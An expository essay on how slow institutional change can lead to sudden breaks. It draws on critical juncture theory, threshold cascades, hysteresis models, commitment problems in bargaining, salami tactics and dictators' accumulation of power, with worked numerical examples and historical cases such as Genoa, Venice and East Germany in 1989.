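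When an opportunity for major change is missed, the change may only be delayed. Capoccia's *Critical Junctures*, a later survey of the field, discusses work by Curt Nichols and Adam Myers on American presidents who took office when the dominant political coalition was vulnerable. When some of these presidents failed to build a new majority, a new political order could still emerge, but much more slowly.

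Actors may also produce an outcome that none of them wanted. According to Stathis Kalyvas, neither the Catholic Church nor conservative politicians in late nineteenth-century Western Europe wanted confessional parties, which are based on religion. But their responses to liberal attacks on the Church led to the creation of such parties in several countries. No such party emerged in France, although the underlying conditions there were similar. Knowing who has power during a juncture is therefore not enough to predict its result.

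### Slow change before the opening

An explanation of sudden institutional change also has to account for why constraints loosen when they do, and why the same crisis has different results in different countries. Soifer (2009), in *What is a Critical Juncture?*, separates permissive conditions, which loosen the usual constraints, from productive conditions, which shape what happens while the constraints are loose. *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis* applies a similar distinction to single events, which can make an outcome possible and can also set off the process that produces it.

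In Brazil's health reform, the transition to democracy was a permissive condition, and the activists' municipal health care was a productive one. The transition might have left the health system much as it was without the activists, and they would probably have had to keep expanding their model town by town if the transition had not happened.

Dan Slater and Erica Simmons use the term "critical antecedents" for earlier differences between countries that combine with events during a shared juncture to produce different outcomes. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson make a related argument about the Black Death, which made labour scarce across Europe. Serfdom declined in the west, where peasants were already slightly better placed to resist their lords, while landlords in the east, who were slightly stronger, eventually tightened their hold over the peasants.

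Slow change can shape a later break by acting as a critical antecedent. Suppose that two countries go to war, and both governments start to make all rules by decree. In the first country, decades of layering had already raised the share of rules made by decree to 70 per cent, while in the second it was 20 per cent. The share therefore rises by 30 percentage points in the first country and by 80 in the second. The break is smaller in the first country, and it may be easier to carry out, because officials and judges there are already used to governing without parliament. If we compared only the size of the final step, the more vulnerable parliament would seem less badly hit.

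Scholars disagree about how far these earlier conditions determine the outcome. Slater and Simmons emphasise them partly because they are easier to generalise about than the decisions of individual leaders. Capoccia replies that favourable conditions often produce no change until someone mobilises the people who want it, and that attempts at change may narrowly fail. Collier and Munck treat the importance of leaders' choices as varying from one juncture to another. This seems more sensible, because researchers who define a juncture as a period of free choice cannot then find that choices were constrained.

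### Where does the break come from?

Scholars who study gradual change object that both models explain well why institutions stay the same but rely on an outside shock, such as a war or a depression, to explain why they change. Collier and Munck list two further complaints, that research on critical junctures underplays what people do and that it neglects gradual change. If people are always reinterpreting and adding to an institution, there is also less reason to study its creation so closely.

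The complaint that the theory neglects people's actions is weak against Capoccia and Kelemen, because their definition depends on choice. A juncture also concerns one institution at a time, so it need not begin with a national crisis. Even when there is a crisis, people have to decide what it means. Mark Blyth argues that business groups in the 1970s persuaded others to see the economic downturn as a problem of inflation, an interpretation that favoured the institutions those groups wanted. But none of this explains what loosened the constraints, so the main objection to critical juncture theory stands.

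Friction theorists argue, more convincingly, that pressure may come from outside but the institution determines how long change is delayed and how large the jump is. Some evidence supports them. Baumgartner and two colleagues studied French government spending from 1820 onwards and found that the punctuated pattern was nearly as strong when they left out periods of war and foreign occupation. In Peter John and Will Jennings's study of the priorities British governments announce in the Queen's Speech, only six of the 27 largest shifts came in the first year of a new government. But Britain has changed its governing party in only about one year in nine since 1945, so six is more than an even spread would give. Most large shifts happened without a change of government, although such a change seems to make one more likely.

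Friction theory takes as given how pressure builds and how much is needed to trigger change. A fuller account would explain how an institution's own operation can increase the pressure or weaken resistance to change, and so cause a rupture from within.

Some sudden changes require no build-up. Steven Levitsky and Victoria Murillo study countries where formal rules are unstable and officials enforce them only sometimes. People there expect the rules to change, so they put little effort into following them, and the rules remain easy to overturn. As a result, sudden changes are common, and soon after one group replaces the rules, another group replaces them again. A sudden change therefore doesn't necessarily mean that pressure had been building for years.

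Capoccia accepts that gradual change is widespread and that the concept of critical junctures may be of limited use in many cases. He thinks the different approaches apply under different conditions, which nobody has yet worked out well enough. Streeck and Thelen also accepted that institutions sometimes develop through long periods of stability broken by short bursts of change. The dispute is therefore mostly about how common each pattern is, which existing studies do not settle.

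### When accumulated pressure is released

In the friction model, an institution changes when accumulated pressure reaches a threshold. If both were visible and the threshold stayed fixed, the date of a change would be easy to forecast. With a threshold of £10 and a gap of £8 that grows by £1 a year, Southam would raise its price in two years. But if a new council is willing to act at £7, the price goes up by £8 at once, although costs have not risen any faster. Baumgartner and colleagues therefore doubt that any fixed level of a social problem will reliably trigger a response. Their model is more useful for predicting the pattern of changes over many years than the date of the next one.

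It also implies that each further year of calm makes the eventual sudden change larger, as long as pressure keeps growing and nobody acts on it. Defenders who veto every small concession may lose more later, unless the pressure fades by itself.

In critical juncture theory, by contrast, accumulated pressure may never lead to change. Something has to loosen the constraints, and then people have to use the opportunity. Capoccia and Kelemen distinguish a juncture from a tipping point, at which a slowly growing cause passes a threshold. Such a cause makes the outcome steadily more likely, so there is no short period in which choices matter far more than usual. Southam's price rise is a tipping point in this sense. A tipping point and a juncture can still occur together, if pressure loosens the constraints and leaders then choose between several possible results.

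Historians disagree about which account fits Britain's Reform Act of 1832, which redistributed seats in the House of Commons and widened the vote. Some attribute it to pressure that had built up continuously over a long period. Thomas Ertman, whose study Capoccia discusses, found instead that demand for parliamentary reform went back to the mid-eighteenth century but rose in economic distress and fell in prosperity or national emergency. He gives much more weight to the choices of the Duke of Wellington and Robert Peel, who led the Tory government before the reform. In 1829 they gave way on Catholic emancipation, which split their party. In November 1830 Wellington declared that he would oppose any reform of parliament, and about two weeks later his government fell.

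One could decide between these accounts by comparing the demand for reform in 1830 with its earlier peaks. If demand was far higher in 1830, friction may be enough to explain the timing. If it was about as high as in earlier years when reform failed, the split among the Tories must explain much more of the timing.

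## How can slow change cause a sudden break without an outside shock?

The friction model does not explain where the pressure for change comes from, but sometimes the institution itself produces it. Over many years, rules can make the people who live under them richer, angrier or better organised, until they no longer have reason to follow the rules. This can lead to a sudden break in at least three ways: cooperation can undermine itself, people who have been waiting for one another can all act at once, or a slowly changing system can reach a tipping point. In each case, the same pressure would not cause a break under slightly different conditions.

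### Causes inside and outside an institution

Gerschewski, in *Explanations of Institutional Change*, a 2021 article, classifies causes of change by where they come from and how quickly they act.

| | Sudden cause | Gradual cause |
|---|---|---|
| From outside | Shock | Erosion |
| From inside | Endogenous rupture | Decay |

Most existing research is about shocks and decay. Gerschewski calls the other two combinations the "missing diagonal", and he particularly wants more research on endogenous ruptures.

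A gradual cause can have a sudden effect. Suppose a king's guards lose a little of their pay every year for thirty years and then mutiny in a single night. Scholars who look for an outside shock to explain the mutiny will find none, and those who study the gradual loss of pay may stop looking before the mutiny happens.

In his article on democratic decline, Gerschewski finds few explanations that rely on a cause outside democratic institutions. Trade and communication with an autocracy, for example, might give it leverage over a democracy, but he finds no systematic evidence of this. Explanations based on internal decay are more common. Milan Svolik argues that elections can force voters to choose between democratic principles and their own party's interests, and that populist leaders exploit this dilemma. Leaders can also turn a democracy's existing laws against their critics. In South Korea,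 indictments for defamation doubled under President Lee Myung-bak.

Gerschewski also hypothesises, but does not test, that erosion keeps a steady pace because the outside force often stays the same, while decay accelerates through internal feedback. However, radioactive decay, his comparison, slows down over time. A sample with a half-life of ten years loses 50 per cent of its atoms in the first decade but only 25 per cent of the original number in the second. Decay accelerates only if each loss makes the next one larger. Steady change can also end in a jump, as with Southam's parking prices, so neither the source of a cause nor its pace is enough to predict a break.

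### Cooperation that undermines itself

*A Theory of Endogenous Institutional Change* (Greif and Laitin, 2004) starts from a problem in game theory. Game theorists often treat institutions as self-enforcing, meaning each person does best by following the rules as long as everyone else does. But if nobody has a reason to behave differently, change can seemingly only come from outside.

Greif and Laitin's solution is the quasi-parameter, a condition that looks fixed in the short run but that the institution itself slowly changes. One example is the age of the population in a country with public pensions. Pensions help old people live longer and give couples less reason to have children, so the population ages. Each person can then expect less from the system, but pensioners and people close to retirement make up more of the electorate, so political support for it grows. Greif and Laitin call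 an institution self-reinforcing if such changes let it survive in a wider range of situations.

A self-undermining institution can survive in fewer and fewer situations as time passes. Greif and Laitin suggest that some dictatorships work this way, drawing on a theory by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. In that theory, a ruler's supporters are most loyal when they are a small share of the people who have a say in choosing a leader, because a new leader could easily do without them. Suppose a ruler depends on 100 supporters out of 1,000 such people. The other 900 get little from the regime, and over the years 500 of them emigrate. The supporters' share doubles from 10 to 20 per cent. They now have a better chance of keeping their place under a rival, so they have less reason to stay loyal.

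In a repeated game, such a process can stay hidden until cooperation ends. Suppose two clans run a port together, and in each period either clan can cooperate or attack. Each earns a reward, R, if both cooperate, and P if both attack. A clan that attacks while the other cooperates earns a larger sum, T (the temptation), but both clans then attack in every later period. The discount factor, δ, is how much a clan values a payoff one period from now compared with the same payoff today.

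Permanent cooperation is worth R ÷ (1 − δ) to a clan. An attack is worth T now and P in every later period, or T + δP ÷ (1 − δ) in total. Cooperation can therefore last as long as

δ ≥ (T − R) ÷ (T − P)

Let R be 3, P be 1 and δ be 0.6. As trade makes the port more valuable, T rises.

| Temptation (T) | Value of attacking | Value of cooperating | What the clans do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.5 | 7.5 | Cooperate |
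| 5 | 6.5 | 7.5 | Cooperate |
| 6 | 7.5 | 7.5 | Cooperate, but only just |
| 6.1 | 7.6 | 7.5 | Fight |

As T rises from 4 to 6, the advantage of cooperating falls from 2 to nothing, but the clans keep cooperating and each still earns 3 per period. Any further rise in T ends cooperation, and each clan's income falls to 1.

The break comes late only if the clans do not foresee it. If both knew that cooperation would end in the tenth period, neither would have anything to lose by attacking in the ninth. Each would then expect an attack in the ninth and have no reason to cooperate in the eighth, and so on back to the present. Greif and Laitin's formal model differs slightly, in that the reward for cooperating falls by a fixed amount each period, but the result is similar. Players who understand the process never cooperate, while those who assume that today's payoffs will last cooperate until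 the condition fails.

Greif and Laitin think such ignorance is realistic. People can't observe everything that affects their situation, and following familiar rules saves them attention. Even when they notice a change, they may not know which new behaviour to expect from others, so they keep behaving as before. Those who understand what is happening may have good reason to keep quiet.

### Genoa and Venice

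Greif and Laitin apply the theory to two Italian trading cities. Genoa's residents formed a self-governing city around 1096 under elected consuls, who represented the main clans. Each of the two strongest clans wanted to dominate the city, but the other's military strength deterred it. Their cooperation brought in trade and wealth, which made Genoa more worth seizing. The clans therefore fortified land, built networks of clients and taught their members to avenge insults to the clan.

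From 1154 the Holy Roman Emperor, Frederick Barbarossa, tried to regain control of northern Italy. The threat gave Genoa's clans a reason to stay united, and the city acquired commercial possessions overseas. In 1164 civil wars in Germany unexpectedly distracted the emperor, and Genoa fell into a long civil war. One clan after another gained control, and each time others challenged it. The collapse looks like a rupture because control had shifted by force and the losers could not count on the old elections to get it back.

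The break had an outside trigger, the emperor's distraction, but this only returned Genoa to about the same level of threat as before 1154, when the city had been at peace. According to Greif and Laitin, the city's wealth and the clans' capacity to fight had changed since then. The outside event largely determined when the break came, but these internal changes explain why Genoa could no longer survive conditions it had survived before.

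In 1194 a later emperor, who needed Genoa's navy, pressed the clans to accept a new arrangement. Each year the city hired an outsider, the podestà, who brought his own soldiers and judges. He received his high wage only at the end of his term, and a clan that had seized the city would have no reason to pay him, so he had a strong interest in resisting a takeover. This restored peace for a time, but the clans continued to arm, and eventually the new arrangement collapsed too.

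Venice's clans had also fought for centuries, over the office of Doge, the city's ruler. In the late eleventh century they came to expect that the rest would unite against any clan that tried to seize power. The city's rules divided offices and profits among the important clans. To choose a Doge, officials first drew thirty names by lot from the Great Council of nobles, and nine more rounds of lots and delegation followed. No committee in this process could include two members of the same family. Arms and clients therefore brought a clan little influence, so it had less reason to spend money on them. As trade grew, each clan also had more to lose from a civil war.

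The port game shows why sharing helped. With δ at 0.6 and P at 1, the condition for cooperation becomes R ≥ 0.4T + 0.6. If the temptation T rises from 6 to 7, the reward R that each clan needs to keep cooperating rises only from 3 to 3.4. Venice's rules gave every important clan a share of the gains and kept the temptation down by limiting what a Doge could hand out to allies.

Cooperation can also end gradually if it consists of many separate relationships. Suppose that 100 independent pairs of traders play the port game, with discount factors spread evenly from 0.4 to 0.8. About 25 pairs have stopped cooperating when the temptation reaches 5, about 50 when it reaches 6, and all 100 when it reaches 11. Self-undermining cooperation ends in a large jump only if a great deal depends on one relationship or many relationships fail at about the same point.

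Constant renegotiation can also prevent pressure from building up. *Explaining Institutional Change* (Aydinonat and Ylikoski 2021) describes a model of the European Union by Henry Farrell and Adrienne Héritier. The Union's treaties can't cover every situation, so the Parliament, the Council and the Commission bargain over informal rules for applying them. When member governments negotiate the next treaty, they may adopt these rules or try to abolish them. If the governments disagree, the rules survive. Power can shift a little in each round of bargaining, so less pressure builds toward a sudden break.

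### People who wait for one another

The port game has only two players, but many institutions depend on the obedience of thousands of people. Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) studies decisions like theirs, where the benefits and drawbacks of each choice depend on how many other people make it. A lone protester may go to prison, for example, while someone in a crowd of 10,000 is fairly safe. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before that person does.

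Suppose that 100 people in a square each have a threshold, the number of others who must be protesting before they join, and that these thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 starts to protest, then the person with a threshold of 1 joins, then the person with a threshold of 2, until all 100 are protesting. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still protest, but nobody would follow. The average threshold would rise only from 49.50 to 49.51, so even an accurate survey of average willingness to protest could not reliably predict the outcome.

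Slow change can set off such a cascade. Suppose one person is always willing to protest alone, and the other 99 have thresholds from 10 to 108. Those with thresholds above 99 would stay at home even if everyone else protested. Because the government rules badly, these 99 thresholds fall by one each year. For eight years only one person protests. In the ninth year discontent grows no faster than before, but the thresholds now run from 1 to 99, so all 100 people protest.

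Kuran's explanation of the fall of communism in Eastern Europe relies on cascades like this. He argued that many people hid their real preferences because expressing them was dangerous. An East German who disliked the government but praised it at work made it look more popular than it was, which discouraged colleagues who also disliked it. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched in Leipzig, and the security forces did not stop them. The crowds grew over the following weeks, and the government opened the Berlin Wall on 9 November. Kuran cites a survey from a few months later in which 76 per cent of East Germans said the revolution had taken them completely by surprise and only 5 per cent said they had expected it.

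The revolution also had important outside causes. The Soviet government had made clear that it would not use its army to save its allies, and Hungary had opened its border with Austria, which gave East Germans a way to leave. Both probably lowered people's thresholds. The case is therefore good evidence that hidden discontent can surface very quickly, but weaker evidence that it would have done so without help from abroad.

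Small accidents can also have large effects. In the version of the square where nobody has a threshold of 1, if a second person starts to protest on impulse, the people with a threshold of 2 will join, and soon everyone will. Two countries with identical thresholds might therefore have very different histories, and a historian might look for a deep cause of a difference that was accidental.

A large cascade requires each protester to bring in at least about one other person on average. Suppose ten people would protest whatever the others did, and every ten protesters bring in five more. The ten bring in five, who bring in two or three, and so on, for a total of about 20. If growing discontent raises the initial number to 11, the total rises to about 22. At this rate, participation increases smoothly with discontent. If every ten protesters bring in nine more, the original ten grow to about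 100. If every ten bring in ten, the protest grows until nobody is left to join.

A cascade doesn't always change the institution, because officials may resist it. *Endogenous Dynamics of Institutional Change* proposes that people who break with official rules can end up changing them, depending on what they gain by breaking away, how much they benefit when their neighbours do the same, and whether the state accommodates them. Early accommodation could turn a possible rupture into an ordinary reform. For example, if thousands of traders ignore a ban on private markets and the government legalises the markets while it is still firmly in control, the old procedures for making laws survive.

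### Tipping points and hysteresis

Thomas Schelling developed a similar theory of collective behaviour at about the same time as Granovetter. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, his main finding was that the same conditions may allow more than one equilibrium. For example, if people attend a university seminar mainly because others do, it can be full every week or almost empty with the same staff and speakers.

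A short equation shows what can happen when pressure slowly rises in a system like this:

dx/dt = r + x − x³

Here x is the balance of control between an institution's defenders and its challengers. It is negative when the defenders are ahead and positive when the challengers are. The rate at which the balance changes is dx/dt, and r is the pressure in the challengers' favour. The x term on the right tends to move whichever side is ahead further ahead, and the −x³ term keeps that lead from growing without limit.

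In politics, an advantage can grow because those who hold power use it to get more. In *A theory of political divergence and gradual institutional change*, Yang models a society in which rulers, elites and commoners form coalitions. The coalitions determine how the state redistributes wealth, and over time this redistribution changes each group's wealth and power.

The balance comes to rest where r + x − x³ equals zero. When r is 0, it can rest at −1, with the defenders in control, or at 1, with the challengers in control. Suppose it starts with the defenders in control and r rises slowly. The table shows where the balance settles as r rises and then falls. The last column is for a simpler equation, dx/dt = r − x, in which advantages do not grow.

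| Pressure (r) | Balance while r rises | Balance while r falls | Balance in the simpler equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | −1.16 | −1.16 | −0.4 |
| −0.2 | −1.09 | 0.88 | −0.2 |
| 0 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −0.88 | 1.09 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 0.4 |

As r rises, the balance shifts slowly away from the defenders until it reaches about −0.58, when r is about 0.385. The state in which they hold control then disappears, and the balance jumps to about 1.15. In the simpler equation, the balance always settles at r, so a small rise in pressure shifts it by the same small amount.

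The defenders can't regain control just by undoing the last small rise in pressure. Even if r returns to 0, where it began, the challengers stay in control. The balance jumps back only when r falls below −0.385, so reversing the jump takes a fall in pressure twice as large as the rise from 0 that caused it. This is called hysteresis.

Stronger feedback keeps the defenders in control for longer and makes the jump larger when they lose it. If the x on the right becomes 0.25x, they lose control when r is only about 0.048, an eighth of the earlier level, but the jump is half as large. If advantages do not grow at all, there is no jump.

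The jump also takes time. If r rises to 0.40 and stays there, the balance takes about 14 units of time to move from −0.63 to 1. If r rises to 0.50, it takes about 5. In the slower case, the balance spends most of that time near its starting point, and for about 11 of the 14 units the defenders could still recover if r fell back to 0.30. If one unit is a year, they might have two or three elections to bring r down, but if it is a day, they have only about 11 days. Before the jump, the system also recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances, which could be a warning sign.

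Hysteresis makes a change harder to reverse, but does not by itself make it a rupture. If the losers can still win back control through the old procedures, even if they now need a much larger majority than before, the change fails the last test for a rupture. It also fails that test if the jump shifts public opinion or wealth but not the power to decide.

The equation is an illustration, and researchers would have to show that a real institution has the necessary feedback. A sudden change is not enough evidence, because the simpler equation also produces one if the pressure rises suddenly. Researchers could also check what happens when the pressure eases. If the old balance soon returns, the simpler equation probably fits better. If it doesn't, there may be a tipping point, although the winners might also have changed the rules to protect themselves.

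### Are the causes visible only afterwards?

Aydinonat and Ylikoski object that quasi-parameters are "placeholders" for whatever indirect effects turn out to matter. Researchers can't tell from the theory in advance which conditions to treat as quasi-parameters, so they have to decide case by case. Aydinonat and Ylikoski also doubt that the formal models add much to the case studies, since most of the explanation comes from the historical details.

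The two Italian cities show why this objection is serious. Greif and Laitin argue that growing wealth undermined cooperation in Genoa but reinforced it in Venice. A researcher who knew only that both cities were getting richer could not have predicted which would break down. If Genoa had stayed peaceful, the researcher could have used the same wealth to explain the peace. Kuran's hidden thresholds have a similar problem, because people reveal them mainly by acting.

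Greif and Laitin accept that their explanations could become circular, and propose testing them on facts they did not use to build the theory. For example, if Venice's rules weakened the clans, marriages between clans should have become more common there than in Genoa.

They also made forecasts about two modern countries. In Estonia, where Russian speakers were about 30 per cent of the population, politics divided people mainly by nationality. Greif and Laitin expected this division to weaken because young Russian speakers had good reason to learn Estonian and assimilate. They expected Nigeria's tribal divisions to last because groups that obtained their own state received a share of the federation's oil revenue. The number of states had grown from 12 after the civil war of the late 1960s to 36 by 1996. These forecasts are better evidence than an explanation written afterwards, but they have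 no dates, so if Estonia's division persists, a defender of the theory can always answer that assimilation needs more time.

A stronger reply is that the theory limits what can count as a quasi-parameter. In the port game, cooperation depends only on T, R, P and δ, so researchers can ask, before anything breaks, which of these the institution is changing and in which direction. An observer in 1150 could have checked who received the profits of trade in Genoa and Venice, and whether the clans were spending their share on fortifications. The observer could not have predicted the year of a break, because nobody could have measured how close the temptation was to its limit, but would have had good reason to think Genoa's peace was becoming more fragile.

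## When does a slow shift of power lead to a fight rather than a bargain?

In the port game, a clan attacks because the port has become more valuable, but a group may also attack because it is getting weaker. Both sides may see the change coming, agree on its size and know that a fight would harm them both, so there should be some deal they both prefer to fighting. Scholars of war have worked out why the two sides sometimes can't reach such a deal, and others have applied their explanation to coups, revolutions and the gradual growth of executive power.

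### Promises that nobody can enforce

Suppose a president and a group of generals share a country's revenue. The president's personal guard is growing, and in a few years it will be able to defeat the generals. He could promise to keep paying them as much as he does today, but once they are weak he will have no reason to keep his word, and no court could make him. The generals know this, so they may prefer a coup now.

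A slow shift of power can lead to a fight when the rising side can't credibly promise to keep to a deal that would leave both sides better off. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) argues that a declining state may start a war for this reason even if it doesn't expect anyone to attack it later, because it fears the terms it will have to accept in peacetime once its rival is stronger. In 1914, German leaders worried about Russia's growing army. A stronger Russia could have pushed harder in the Balkans without attacking Germany, and no one could have enforced a promise to hold back. Fearon doubts that this problem caused the war on its own, since German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, but it made them more willing to risk one.

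Most domestic shifts of power don't lead to violence because groups within a country, unlike states, usually have a higher authority to enforce their agreements. But they too lack independent enforcement when the rising side is gaining control of the courts, police or army that would uphold the deal. Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, found the same mechanism in explanations of revolutions, civil wars and international conflict.

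### How large a step brings a fight?

Suppose the prize is worth 1 in each period, and whoever wins a fight keeps all of it from then on. The declining side would win with probability p, and fighting costs it d once. If it waits one period, its chance of winning falls by Δ. As in the port game, δ is the discount factor. Fighting now is worth

p ÷ (1 − δ) − d

If the declining side waits, the rising side can give it at most the whole of this period's prize, which is worth 1. From the next period on, the rising side will concede only what fighting would then yield. Waiting is therefore worth at most

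1 + δ × [(p − Δ) ÷ (1 − δ) − d]

The declining side fights if the first amount is larger than the second, which simplifies to

δΔ ÷ (1 − δ) > (1 − p) + (1 − δ)d

The left side is what the declining side loses in later periods by being weaker. On the right, 1 − p is the most the rising side can offer this period beyond what the declining side's present strength is worth, and (1 − δ)d is the gain from delaying the cost of a fight. This is Fearon's condition with the terms rearranged.

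If δ is 0.9, p is 0.6 and d is 1, the left side is 9Δ and the right side is 0.5, so the declining side fights if Δ is more than about 0.056. If its chance of winning is about to fall from 0.6 to 0.3 in one step, fighting is worth 5 and waiting is worth at most 2.8, so it fights. If the same fall takes six steps of 0.05, each step is below the limit, and the rising side can keep the peace by conceding enough in each period.

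| Period | Declining side's chance of winning | Share of the prize that keeps the peace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| 7 onwards | 0.30 | 0.20 |

After discounting, these shares are worth 5 to the declining side, the same as fighting at the start. To prevent a fight over the single large step, the rising side would have to give up 3.2 in one period, when the prize is only 1. It can't promise the rest for later, because it will have no reason to keep that promise. The total shift is the same in both cases, but only the slower one lets the rising side spread its concessions over enough time to prevent a fight.

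The declining side also looks well treated until its decline ends. Its share then drops from 0.70 to 0.20 in one period without a fight, because the rising side no longer has to compensate it for further losses.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a more general rule. A fight follows when the shift of power in one period is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what would be left of the prize after each side received as much as it could secure by fighting. The rule also covers first-strike advantages, since a side that holds back gives its opponent the chance to strike first.

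Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* contrasts the gradual economic rise of Japan and West Germany in the 1980s, which the United States never treated as a security threat, with a state's decision to build nuclear weapons, which would transform the balance of power at once. This fits the theory that sudden shifts are more likely than gradual ones to lead to war, but the United States may also have felt unthreatened because Japan and West Germany were its allies.

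### When small steps are not enough

In the example, six steps keep the peace only because they take six periods. Suppose a period is a year and the rising side takes its six steps two months apart. The prize for two months is worth about 0.17, which is too little to compensate the declining side for a loss of 0.05, so it fights. The largest loss it would accept in a two-month step is about 0.009. Dividing a rapid change into smaller steps therefore doesn't prevent a fight unless the losers also receive more before the change is complete.

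The limit is also lower for people who care more about the future. If δ is 0.99, it falls from 0.056 to about 0.004, and even the six yearly steps lead to a fight.

The total shift can matter too. Powell considers fights that permanently destroy part of the prize instead of imposing a single cost. If a fight destroys a fifth of the prize, a very patient declining side will tolerate any one-time shift of up to about 0.25. But Krainin (2015) showed that slow, persistent shifts can also cause preventive wars, sometimes after a delay.

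In the six-step decline, suppose δ is 0.99 and fighting destroys a fifth of the prize. If the declining side fights at the start, when its chance of winning is 0.6, it gets an average of 0.48 per period (0.6 × 0.8). Once that chance has fallen to 0.3, the rising side could get 0.56 by fighting, so it won't leave its rival more than 0.44. Even if the declining side received the whole prize during the six periods of decline, waiting would be worth about 47.3 in total, less than the 48 it could expect from fighting at the start. Small steps are therefore safest for the rising side when the declining side is impatient or can't see where the steps will end.

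### Salami tactics

A rising side can also shift power by taking pieces of whatever is in dispute. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and conflict, called this salami tactics and illustrated it with a child who has been told not to go into the water. The child puts its feet in, then wades a little, and no single step seems worth punishing. The phrase is usually credited to the Hungarian communist leader Mátyás Rákosi, whose party removed its rivals one group at a time in the late 1940s.

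*Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon, 1996) models a slow shift of power. Suppose two states each hold half of a territory, and each state's chance of winning a war equals its share. Each year the challenger takes a slice, and the defender either accepts the loss or fights. If the defender's yearly discount factor, δ, is 0.9, losing a slice for good is as bad as losing ten times its yearly value at once. If a war would do the defender damage worth 1, delaying it by a year saves 0.1. The defender will therefore give up any slice worth 0.01 a year or less.

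After 40 periods the defender's share has fallen from 50 per cent to 10 per cent. The defender would have gone to war if the challenger had demanded all of this at once, but each time it had to decide only about the next 1 per cent. Giving way is not a mistake, because the defender does exactly as well as it would by fighting. The challenger keeps everything the two save by avoiding a war.

Fearon found that the defender resists more when a concession would make the challenger stronger, but not enough to stop the challenger's gains. If the territory had no effect on military strength, the challenger could take 0.1 at once and would then have to stop. When territory does add to strength, the challenger needs ten periods to take as much, but then keeps taking more.

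The process can also stop by itself. If the odds of winning a fight change only half as much as the territory does, the challenger stops taking slices once it holds 70 per cent, because the defender still has a 40 per cent chance of winning and would fight for the rest. A parliament might be in a similar position if it had lost many of its powers but could still refuse to approve taxes.

War becomes possible if even the smallest possible concession is too large, or if a small gain, such as control of a river crossing or mountain pass, greatly changes the odds of winning a fight. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused partly because they didn't trust him to stop there, and a war followed. In domestic politics, control of the army or of the body that counts votes could have the same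 effect. The side that gives up either may be unable to resist further demands, even though the transfer may look like a minor administrative change.

*Salami Tactics* (2021) identifies five conditions that make taking small gains one at a time attractive to expanding states: retaliation would be damaging, the victim is unlikely to reverse the gain, the gain is easy to make, the expanding state can calm fears about what it will do next, and there is more to take. Hidden moves are even harder to resist. According to *Unobserved Offers Bargaining*, a defender may be unable to deter claims if the challenger doesn't know which ones the defender has noticed.

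### Dictators and their allies

Dictators depend on generals, ministers and party leaders who could remove them. Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), counted 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups by regime insiders removed 205 of them, about two thirds, while popular uprisings removed 32.

Svolik's *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* models a dictator who can use his position to take power from his allies. They can threaten a coup to deter him, but they see only part of what he does and a coup might fail, so they let some power grabs pass. The dictatorship is "contested" while the allies can still credibly threaten to remove him. If he survives enough power grabs, the threat stops being credible and the dictatorship becomes "established".

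Suppose each dictator makes one grab for power a year, each grab carries a 20 per cent risk of a successful coup by his allies, and that risk falls to zero once he has survived four grabs. Of 100 dictators, about 59 will fall in the first four years and 41 will become established.

In Svolik's data, coups similarly become less likely the longer a dictator has been in office. This fits the model's prediction but doesn't prove that dictators become safer by accumulating power. The average risk would also decline over time if some dictators were strong from the start and the weak ones lost power early.

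An attempt to stop a dictator from gaining power can also help him gain it faster. Timoneda and coauthors studied dictatorships in 114 countries between 1946 and 2010 and found that leaders quickly took power from their ruling coalitions after failed coups. Failed assassinations and the outbreak of civil wars, which came from outside the regime, had no such effect. A failed coup presumably shows the leader which allies are disloyal and gives him a reason to remove them.

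### Can a ruler credibly stop?

Svolik's dictators keep taking power as long as no one stops them. Luo (2023), in *Self-Enforcing Power Dynamics*, asks whether a ruler and an opposition could agree on a limit to the ruler's power with no outside authority to enforce it. In his model, the ruler sometimes gets a chance to become stronger, up to a maximum set by conditions such as geography and military technology. The opposition sometimes gets a chance to fight, but less often as the ruler's power grows.

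Peace can last if both sides recognise a limit below the physical maximum and the opposition would fight any ruler who went beyond it. This is possible only if the maximum is neither very high nor very low. Several limits may work equally well, which could help explain why some dictators share much more power than others. But unless the maximum is fairly low, mutual suspicion can also be self-fulfilling. An opposition that expects the ruler to take everything will fight at its first opportunity, and a ruler who expects a fight has little reason to hold back.

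In their review of research on power sharing, Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) distinguish between sharing the benefits of office and sharing power. A ruler can share the benefits by giving rivals money or ministries, but a real power-sharing deal also needs a way to enforce it. For example, rivals who command their own troops can punish a ruler who stops paying them. However, they can also use those troops for a coup.

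A rising side might also avoid a fight by giving away some of its new strength. Fearon interprets the European practice of "compensation" this way. A state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals make gains too, which reduced their incentive to attack it.

Other models deal with elected leaders and don't require anyone to use force. Howell, Shepsle and Wolton (2023), in *Executive absolutism*, study an executive who repeatedly claims new authority and a court that could permanently stop these claims. The court never does, because it also wants the executive to be able to handle future crises. It may have good reasons for each decision, but the executive's authority keeps growing. The court, the defender in this model, gives way because it values what the executive can do with more power, whereas Fearon's defender gives way to avoid the losses from fighting.

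Luo also describes a model he developed with Adam Przeworski in which an incumbent in a democracy builds up an electoral advantage. Suppose each change to the electoral rules is worth two percentage points to the governing party. After one change, the opposition needs 52 per cent of the vote to win, and after five it needs 60. Voters who like the government's policies may accept each change, and by the time they turn against the government they may no longer have the votes to remove it.

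### The early strike and the final seizure

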